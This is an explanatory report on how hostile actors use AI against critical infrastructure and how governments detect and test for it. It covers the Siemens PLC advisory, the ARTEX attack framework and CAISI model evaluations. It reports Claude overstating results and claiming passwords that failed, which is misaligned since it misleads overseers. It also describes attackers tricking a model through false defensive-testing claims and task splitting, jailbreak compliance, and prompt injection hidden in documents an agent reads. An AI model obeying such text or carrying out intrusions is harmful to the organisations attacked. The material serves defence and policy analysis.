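# Hostile use of AI and the protection of critical infrastructure: threat research, testing and monitoring

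## Hostile actors, AI tools and critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects their security in two ways. Hostile actors (states, criminal groups, terrorists and individuals who intend harm) can use AI to prepare and carry out attacks. The utilities and companies that run the infrastructure are also adding AI to their own operations, where attackers can tamper with it or it can malfunction. Government researchers study the threat from hostile actors by collecting evidence of real misuse and by testing what AI models can do, both in cyberattacks and in helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Testing and monitoring the operators' own AI is separate work, closer to industrial engineering.

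A town water utility makes a convenient running example. Its equipment is ordinary, and hackers went after a great many such utilities in 2026.

### The computers in a water plant

A water utility has two kinds of computer systems. Its information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and customer records. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run the physical process, including drawing water from a river or well, dosing it with chemicals and pumping it into the mains. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves, do much of the OT work. A PLC reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs, repeating this cycle many times a second. For example, the program might start a pump when the water in a tank drops below one level and stop it when the water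 reaches a higher level.

A fault in OT can cause physical damage because that loop ends in moving machinery. If the billing system goes down, the utility loses money and perhaps data, but it can usually restore the system from a backup. If a PLC works from a wrong level reading, a pump may run until the tank overflows or the motor burns out. A valve that shuts too fast sends a pressure wave down the pipe that can split a main. A dosing fault puts too much or too little disinfectant into drinking water. Engineers guard against these faults with relief valves, float switches and manual controls that work independently of the PLC, so hacking a controller does not always damage the plant. But small utilities in particular tend to connect controllers to the internet so that staff can check remote pumping stations without driving to them, and that gives outsiders a way in.

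*Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a count by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): in July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed American water systems through their programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Only some of the attacks disrupted operations. In the last week of July, hackers hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026) describes a disruption that temporarily cut off water to parts of Clayton County, Georgia, which officials were investigating as a possible cyberattack. CISA advised utilities to take exposed PLCs and other operational technology (OT) off the internet as soon as possible, according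 to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*.

Neither attacking nor defending critical infrastructure requires AI. Hackers were breaking into industrial controllers long before chatbots could help them, and AI adds to an existing problem for utilities.

### Three dangers

Suppose the utility now buys an AI system that forecasts water demand and recommends when to run the pumps and how much chemical to add. The utility's managers must consider three dangers.

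**An attacker uses AI against the utility.** This danger exists even if the utility uses no AI itself. The attacker might use a model to write a convincing email to a plant operator, or to produce attack code faster than he could alone. There is at least some evidence that attackers already use AI this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*, American agencies say that hackers targeting Siemens controllers have used AI tools to generate their scripts. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in tests, Anthropic's model Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs of the sort that water utilities use.

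**An attacker manipulates the utility's own AI.** An attacker who wants the dosing system to give bad recommendations might feed it false sensor readings, corrupt its training data, or break into the server and alter the software. Academic work has concentrated on inputs mathematically crafted to make a model err. Yet *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a survey of threats to AI systems, concludes that ordinary hacking of the AI part of a system is often more practical for someone who already has access to the network. If so, much of the defence is familiar, such as passwords, updates and keeping networks apart, but some of it is not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, catalogued attacks that make AI malfunction by exposing it to untrustworthy data and found no foolproof defence against them.

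**The AI fails without an attacker.** The tanks can run low because the forecasting model was trained on a run of mild summers and recommends too little pumping in a heatwave. The same can happen if a technician replaces a sensor with one that reports in different units, or if the operators stop checking the model's advice after a year of good recommendations.

This division comes from guidelines that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) released on 29 April 2024. DHS based it on risk assessments. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* explains that independent regulators and the agencies responsible for the 16 sectors that the United States treats as critical completed these assessments in January 2024, and CISA looked for patterns across them. The DHS categories are somewhat wider than the water example suggests.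 According to IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, attacks using AI include automated physical attacks as well as hacking, and attacks on AI include interrupting its service. DHS kept the same three categories in a voluntary framework for infrastructure operators late in 2024. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) noted that no comprehensive regulation existed at the time. Legal definitions of "high-risk" AI, where they exist, set different boundaries.

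All three dangers can look alike from the control room, for example as a low tank or an abnormal chlorine reading, but the right response depends on the cause. A utility that mistakes false sensor data for a malfunction will recalibrate its equipment and leave the intruder in its systems. Research is also divided by cause. A government laboratory can measure how much a model helps an attacker without access to a water plant, but checking whether a plant's dosing system is safe requires tests in that plant or a good copy of it.

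### Models, agents and uplift

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The utility's demand forecaster is a narrow model that does one job. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the same model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft an email.

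On its own, a model only produces output such as text. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run a command and use the result to choose what to do next. This matters for security because someone who asks a chatbot for advice still has to understand the answer and carry out each step, whereas an agent can carry out many of the steps itself.

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It loses most of that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run where the developer cannot monitor it. Users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Government testers therefore examine open-weight models too. NIST lists assessments of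 DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. To test closed models, testers need access from the developers, who grant it on negotiated terms.

Whether a model *can* answer a dangerous question is only part of what the testers need to know. They also want to know its uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other resources they have. In its simplest form,

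$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{without AI}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of people who complete the task. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices manage a task with an internet connection, and 35 of another 100 manage it when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that explains perfectly how a PLC works gives almost none if the manufacturer's manual is online and just as clear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, plans this sort of comparison for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes studies that set less-skilled people with AI against people who have only the internet.

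The figure depends heavily on who takes part. An expert who would have succeeded anyway shows no uplift by this measure, even if the model saved her three weeks, so researchers may need to measure time and quality as well. The methods are still changing, and NIST is accepting public comments on a draft document about evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

### Who the hostile actors are

Uplift varies with the user, so it helps to know who the users might be. Governments usually sort them by their aims and existing capabilities.

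State intelligence and military services have more trained staff and money than other hostile actors, and the patience to stay inside a network for years. They may want to steal secrets, put pressure on a rival, or gain access to another country's power grid for use in a crisis. An AI model is unlikely to teach their staff much new about hacking, but it can let the same staff attack more targets.

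Criminal groups want money, which makes them more predictable. They steal data to sell, or lock up a victim's computers and demand payment. Their skill varies widely, and weaker groups buy tools from stronger ones. A water utility is an attractive target for extortion because it cannot stay shut for long. The concern with these groups is largely the volume of attacks, and AISI's research agenda lists "the scaling of profitable cybercrime" among its concerns.

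Terrorists want to frighten a population or to kill for a political or religious cause. They generally have less technical skill than a state service, and they are less deterred by the threat of retaliation or prison. This is much of the reason officials focus on biological and chemical weapons, where a lack of expertise has been one of the obstacles. An AI model that supplied the expertise would reduce that obstacle.

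Lone individuals have the fewest resources and the widest range of motives, from ideology to a grudge against a former employer. Some also have inside knowledge. A contractor who once installed a utility's controllers may know the plant better than any foreign intelligence officer. He has no colleagues, but an AI agent might do some of the work they would have done. AISI wants to find out how far AI lets less sophisticated actors do things they otherwise couldn't, and lone individuals are the clearest case.

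In practice, these categories overlap. States hire criminals, and some groups that pose as independent activists work for a government. During the attacks on American water systems, Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that groups linked to Iran were suspected, while Kann and Yamanouchi wrote that "cybercriminals" had breached the two Georgia utilities. Both descriptions could be right, and a utility can seldom tell from its own records who attacked it.

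### The public bodies and how their work grew

In the United States, DHS, the department for domestic security, issues guidance to infrastructure operators and runs a research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate. CISA, a DHS agency, warns operators about attacks and advises them on defence. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates the attacks as crimes, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to it after 27 July 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and also assesses foreign models. In the United Kingdom, AISI runs similar tests on frontier models and researches ways to reduce the risks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's technical authority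 on cyber security, including the security of AI.

Much of this is recent. In April 2023 Dimitri Kusnezov, head of the DHS science directorate, had few cases to cite and was still speaking mainly about the future. Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm* reports that he warned that more autonomous networks behind water and power would need to be better secured and understood, and called for standards before the threat arrived. The directorate later published a study of threats from "adversarial" AI, which CISA's *Partner AI Publications* lists alongside assessments by the NCSC.

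Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on matters such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, leave aside bias and freedom of speech, and gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The extent of the change is debatable, since Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its later research agenda still covers AI systems that escape human control. In June 2025, according to NIST, the US commerce secretary also re-established the US AI Safety Institute under a new name, CAISI.

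### "Super intelligence" in US documents

American official documents have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to make the change. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The new term therefore also applies to the water utility's demand forecaster.

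In the NIST title *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, "SI" means AI in general, including models already on sale. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On its NIST page, CAISI is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most of its published work carries the older name.

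Both terms are still in use. Giella found both on federal websites in December 2026, and California has ordered its own agencies to keep saying AI. Existing statutes and regulations also keep their wording. But the two terms may not keep the same meaning, because the federal order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition of SI.

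## How governments detect the hostile use of AI

A water utility that finds an intruder in its control system will find it even harder to tell whether the intruder used AI than to identify the intruder. A script written by a model can look much like one copied from a hacking forum. Most of the public evidence about AI use comes from sources other than the victim, often the companies whose models the attackers used. Governments have to combine it with information from victims and government intelligence agencies.

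### Where the evidence comes from

If a utility reports a break-in, investigators can copy the affected machines and look for programs the attacker left, commands they ran and addresses they connected from. This forensic work can be very detailed, but it starts only after somebody notices a problem, and a small utility may keep few logs. Investigators learn more when they also obtain a server where the attacker kept tools and stolen data.

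Security firms' products run on customers' machines and send back records, called telemetry, of suspicious programs and connections. A firm may therefore see the same tool at hundreds of customers, while each victim sees it only once. The firm receives no telemetry from utilities that have not bought its products.

AI companies' records can show what an attacker asked for, what the model produced and which commands an agent ran, information that victims and security firms normally don't have. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it to move between machines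 inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers therefore used AI before the attack began, at a stage the victim never sees.

Intelligence agencies also collect information secretly. They gather signals intelligence by intercepting communications or breaking into attackers' computers, and human intelligence from people such as informants in criminal gangs. Either can reveal names and plans that victims' logs don't contain. Agencies seldom publish the details, because targets who learn of an intercept will change how they communicate.

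Some organisations can compare several kinds of evidence. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Google's Gemini models, intrusions investigated by its Mandiant division and the company's own research.

### Signs that an attacker used AI

Analysts look for signs that would be common if the attacker had used AI and rare if he hadn't. The ratio of those two frequencies determines how far a sign should move them:

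$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{no AI} \mid \text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no AI})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{no AI})}$$

The style of an attack script can suggest that an AI wrote it. Models tend to write tidy scripts with a comment explaining nearly every step. If, hypothetically, 60% of AI-written attack scripts and 20% of human-written ones look like this, an analyst who started at even odds that a script was AI-written should move to three to one, or 75%. That justifies a closer look but not much more, and an attacker can delete the comments in seconds.

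Malware that calls a language model while it runs is much stronger evidence, because the call proves that the program uses AI, though not that a model wrote it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy AI-enabled malware that changed its behaviour as it ran.

A person can't type several requests a second, but ordinary scripts have worked at that speed for decades, so speed alone shows only that an intrusion is automated. Speed is stronger evidence of AI when the steps also vary, for example when the intruder meets an unfamiliar error message and tries something sensible a second later.

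Prompts and logs are the best evidence that an attacker used AI. Investigators who seize the attacker's computer or obtain the account records can read the prompts and compare the code the model wrote with the code on the victim's machine. But AI companies can see only how their own models are used, and police rarely seize the computer of a hacker in a hostile country.

Analysts often have to rely on judgement rather than proof. For example, Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, wrote that his team at Google had identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) "that we believe was developed with the assistance of AI". The absence of these signs is not evidence that a person wrote the code, even when it looks clean and ordinary.

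### The Siemens advisory

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The agencies warned that hackers were targeting these industrial controllers in six sectors, including energy, water and chemicals.

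The agencies present as observed fact that the hackers used public scanning services to find controllers exposed to the internet, took advantage of weak or default passwords, and read and wrote data on the controllers, using AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools.

The agencies inferred that the activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" to prepare for disrupting critical infrastructure. They reason that reading a controller's memory shows an attacker how the plant works, and writing to it tests whether the attacker could later change what a pump does. This is plausible, but someone practising with no plan to attack could leave the same traces, and the advisory says only that the read and write operations were "potentially" for these ends. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity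 as mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

The August advisory doesn't name the attackers, victims or AI model, or say how many controllers were affected. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) notes that federal agencies had warned in July about Iran-affiliated hackers targeting PLCs from Siemens and other makers. The August advisory may concern the same hackers, but it doesn't say so. Several of the agencies referred Greig's questions to the NSA and the White House, and neither replied before he published.

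The most important gap is that the agencies don't explain how they know that AI generated the scripts. They might have judged by the style of the code, received account records from an AI company, or intercepted the hackers' messages. The style of the code would justify a modest suspicion, while account records or intercepted messages would make the claim close to certain. The NSA (2026) put out its own press release about the advisory, which suggests but doesn't prove that the evidence came from signals intelligence.

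The agencies also say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts for industrial systems. This may well be true, but they offer no measurements to support it. According to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens replied that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities, only new techniques against devices that owners may have configured badly or run insecurely. A spokesman confirmed that the new techniques included AI-generated code. If that is right, AI helped the hackers exploit existing weaknesses more quickly.

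Doubts about AI's role hardly matter to a town water utility, because the agencies' advice works whether a person or an AI wrote the script. The agencies repeat the familiar advice to take controllers off the internet, and also tell operators to install updates, set passwords, and watch for connections at odd hours or changes that match no work order. They placed no limits on sharing the warning, and WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed it to water utilities the next day. The agencies asked victims to report the time and place of an incident, the type of activity, the equipment and the number of people affected. They didn't ask whether AI was involved, which few pump operators could have known.

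The doubts matter more to a government that wants to know how fast the threat is growing.

### What Anthropic and Google found

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had built an agentic attack framework, software that connects a model to hacking tools so that the model can carry out several stages of an intrusion. The framework ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions. It split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies,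 and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It inferred this partly from the pace, which reached several operations a second. It also noticed that Claude received far more data than it produced, which is consistent with sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

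This is good evidence that Claude did most of the work, but the percentage is less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say what it counted, which could be requests, tasks or hours. In its two worked examples, Claude works for one to six hours and a person reviews the results for two to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be somewhere between 1 and 14%, a little below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives.

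The logs were also not fully reliable, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who reads in the logs that Claude broke into a database still has to check with the database's owner.

A year later, Google's main case relied more on what the attackers had left on a server. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts called "exploit_agent". The system compared widely used software before and after each security update to work out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. Data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

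There is little doubt that the attackers in this case used AI, because the tool itself was an AI system. Their identity is less clear. Google relied on Russian-language comments in the code, including a note on where to enter the keys that give access to AI models. The author of the comments may normally write in Russian or may have used it to mislead investigators, and Google didn't name a group or a state.

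The term "fully automated" also needs qualifying. Otto writes that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Somebody still built the system, supplied the keys and presumably had plans for the results. Even so, the intrusion was more automated than what Anthropic saw in 2025, when a person had to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

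Compared with these two accounts, the Siemens advisory has the most direct bearing on infrastructure and the weakest published evidence that AI was involved.

### Complaints about thin evidence

Critics of Anthropic's 2025 report objected that nobody outside the company could check it. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints connected with an attack, which security firms usually publish so that others can search their own records for them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it argued in the same report that defenders need Claude. Google has one too, since its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the November 2026 findings together with a product for defending against such attacks.

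Anthropic said in the 2025 report that it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations. Another possible defence of not publishing file fingerprints is that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, so many of the fingerprints would have matched legitimate software. But that wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from publishing internet addresses.

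Anthropic's later reporting is better. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does list indicators of compromise, and it includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story on WDBO's website. Anthropic also describes Russian-linked spies who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had published an account of the same method in July, so the hacking very likely happened. Anthropic also reports that AI agents rebuilt the spies' malware whenever a security product detected it, and the evidence for that is in Anthropic's own logs.

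People still make this complaint. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who dismissed the September report as more claims "that cannot be verified". That overstates the problem for the hotel attacks, but it is about right for how much of the work Claude did, which outsiders could determine only by examining the logs.

### Blind spots and the wider pattern

Even better-documented company reports would leave out a lot. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. An open-weight model run on a hacker's own computer leaves no account records, and exploit_agent used locally run models alongside frontier ones. Other attackers use stolen access. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a criminal ran Claude for about three weeks with a key stolen from a victim. SecurityBrief US describes another intruder who switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account. In both cases,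 the account records would at first point to the victim.

The published cases aren't a random sample. Anthropic says those in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to analyse. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Careless attackers are probably over-represented too. One criminal in the 2026 report exposed the address of his own server. A disciplined intelligence service would try to avoid such mistakes, so its operations may be missing from the published cases.

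John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". If he is right, investigators learn very little from finding that an attack involved AI. They would learn more from knowing what the AI did and whether the attack would have failed without it, but that is much harder to establish after the fact.

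The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released *AI and Cybersecurity* on 20 November 2026. The report concludes that AI extends the reach and impact of traditional attacks, for example through more convincing phishing emails, and that AI agents that can handle several stages of an attack are an emerging trend. It gives two examples. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign and broke into devices with weak passwords. In June, investigators revealed that attackers had built a laboratory where AI agents tested malware against security products.

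GAO interviewed officials, academics and companies and held a multi-day meeting of experts, so its general conclusion has some independent support. But it took both examples from industry reporting, so citing GAO to confirm companies' accounts of such attacks risks counting the same evidence twice. Several of GAO's experts named insufficient data sharing as a key problem, and one of its policy options is to improve the exchange of threat information. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that government and industry build a shared system for tracking breaches and identifying similar attacks.

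The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework for tracking how AI-enabled hacking abilities change over time, so analysts have to rely on indirect figures. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI finding flaws for attackers could explain the rise, but so could defenders getting better at noticing attacks, and the count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

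## How researchers examine the tools attackers use

Investigators who obtain a copy of an attack tool can see directly what its AI does. Most such tools have four parts, and researchers learn something different from each: a model, software that controls the model, conventional hacking tools, and the servers and accounts that everything runs on.

The model is the part of the tool that chooses the next step, and researchers can usually test it without the rest. They test how hard a task it can complete and how much that costs. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at hacking a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but a criminal with a thousand possible victims may care more about the price of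 each attempt than the success rate.

The controlling software connects the model to the other tools. Its code shows where a person has to approve something, and so how much human direction the tool requires. Researchers need logs to find out how much direction attackers actually give. They also have to be careful about crediting the model with a success, because the same model can do much better with better controlling software. They can separate the two effects by changing either the model or the software and keeping the other fixed.

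The conventional tools include network scanners, password testers and remote-access programs, many of them older than the AI. These tools leave many of the traces found on a victim's machines. Security software that recognises a remote-access program will detect it whether a person or an agent installed it. Researchers can use the servers and internet addresses linked to a tool to estimate how widely it has spread.

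### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) dates the release to August. Attackers were using it by August.

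ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one, which can be a commercial model such as Claude or an open-weight model. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators analysed. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards when attackers described the work as penetration testing. If an AI company bans attackers, they may therefore just switch models.

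On 8 October the developer removed the code from GitHub, after stating that criminals had abused it and that he wasn't responsible for their crimes. Copies kept circulating. On 21 October Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. In several cases the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. CrowdStrike, a security firm, linked ARTEX to another China-based group, Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

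The FBI's first alert, issued on 13 November, also reported attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which hackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. It said the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems. But according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), Microsoft had described *attempts* to sign in to that many, so the number of break-ins could be much smaller.

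The NCSC published its analysis, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The agency attributed much of the increase to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It considered ARTEX the main framework at the time but named five others, including Cairn and PentAGI, and expected the tools in use to change.

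CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reached subscribers on 1 December. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA gave no total and that a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) notes that Switzerland, Italy and Germany put out similar alerts.

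On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the warning about ARTEX to AI attack frameworks in general. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI didn't identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and announced no arrests.

### Counting consoles and addresses

An operator controls ARTEX through a web page called a console. Every version of ARTEX displays the same small browser icon, so researchers can search records of internet scans for it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 exposed consoles from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the code. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after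 the removal.

There could be far fewer than 8,427 attackers, because many of the consoles belong to researchers and to security staff testing their own organisations. The count is by internet address, so a console that moves to another server appears twice. It is also a running total. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported 1,465 machines with exposed consoles in early November. However, none of these counts includes consoles behind firewalls.

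Removing the code clearly failed to contain ARTEX, but it is unclear whether the removal backfired, because nobody knows how many consoles there would have been without the removal. Reports of the attacks were also publicizing ARTEX in the same weeks, and somebody posted an English translation on the day of the removal. Other users had copied the translation more than 6,900 times by 24 November.

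The FBI's December announcement also lists internet addresses linked to malicious activity. Constantin (2026) counts 102 of them in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. One attacker can use many addresses, and a cloud company may since have given an address to an innocent customer, so the FBI recommends checking each one before blocking it. The list is probably most useful for searching old records. If a water utility finds one of the addresses in its October logs, it should investigate, but blocking the same address in December might only cut off a supplier.

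Some of the other traces are just as easy to change. The word "artex" may appear in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself, but attackers can pick another label, and some choose reassuring words such as "authorized". ReversingLabs, a security firm, analysed 184 copies of ARTEX from 11 modified versions and found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes, according to The Hacker News. ARTEX also runs on the attacker's server, so there is no ARTEX program to find on the victim's machines.

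Behaviour is a better guide. The FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords as signs. CISA recommends watching for large bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing connections. The NCSC considers current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. An agent that slows down to avoid attention would at least lose some of its speed advantage.

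### How automated, and how new

The FBI calls ARTEX an example of a shift towards "largely automated" attacks. The Hacker News points out, however, that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far. Both descriptions can be right, because an operator can make the most important decision, which company to target, and leave almost all the commands to an agent. Constantin's article goes too far when it describes tools that automate "every step", since the FBI referred only to "multiple phases" of an intrusion.

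Officials largely agree that the attacks are familiar. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA found that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC does refer to "an uplift in capability", but the advantages it lists are speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low cost.

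Those advantages matter a great deal to a small organisation. A town water utility with a forgotten password on an old web page may have been safe because no skilled hacker would spend an afternoon looking for it. An agent can find it in minutes with little effort from the attacker. The techniques in the FBI's November alert mostly concern websites, cloud accounts and office networks, so an intruder is more likely to get in through the utility's billing system or a contractor's login than through a pump controller. The intruder could then try to reach the OT if the utility hasn't kept it separate from the office network.

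The public evidence is weaker for the FBI's claim that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) also concludes that such frameworks lower the skill attackers need. This is plausible, since the software handles much of the technical work. But Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, two of the best-documented users, are experienced hackers. Their attacks are good evidence that ARTEX saves such hackers time, but they show little about what a beginner could do with it.

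### Testing downloadable and foreign models

Because ARTEX works with almost any model, its strength depends heavily on the models available to attackers. Governments test these models for hacking skill, resistance to malicious requests, and security flaws that endanger their users.

CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models, published in September 2025, covered all three subjects and preceded similar work on Kimi. The testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

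CAISI also tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. This flaw could harm a utility even if its staff are honest, for example when its AI assistant opens an invoice that contains a hidden command. The FBI gave a similar warning in December 2026 and recommended that AI tools reading outside material be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval.

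CAISI next examined Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST describes it as the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, both in hacking and in other subjects.

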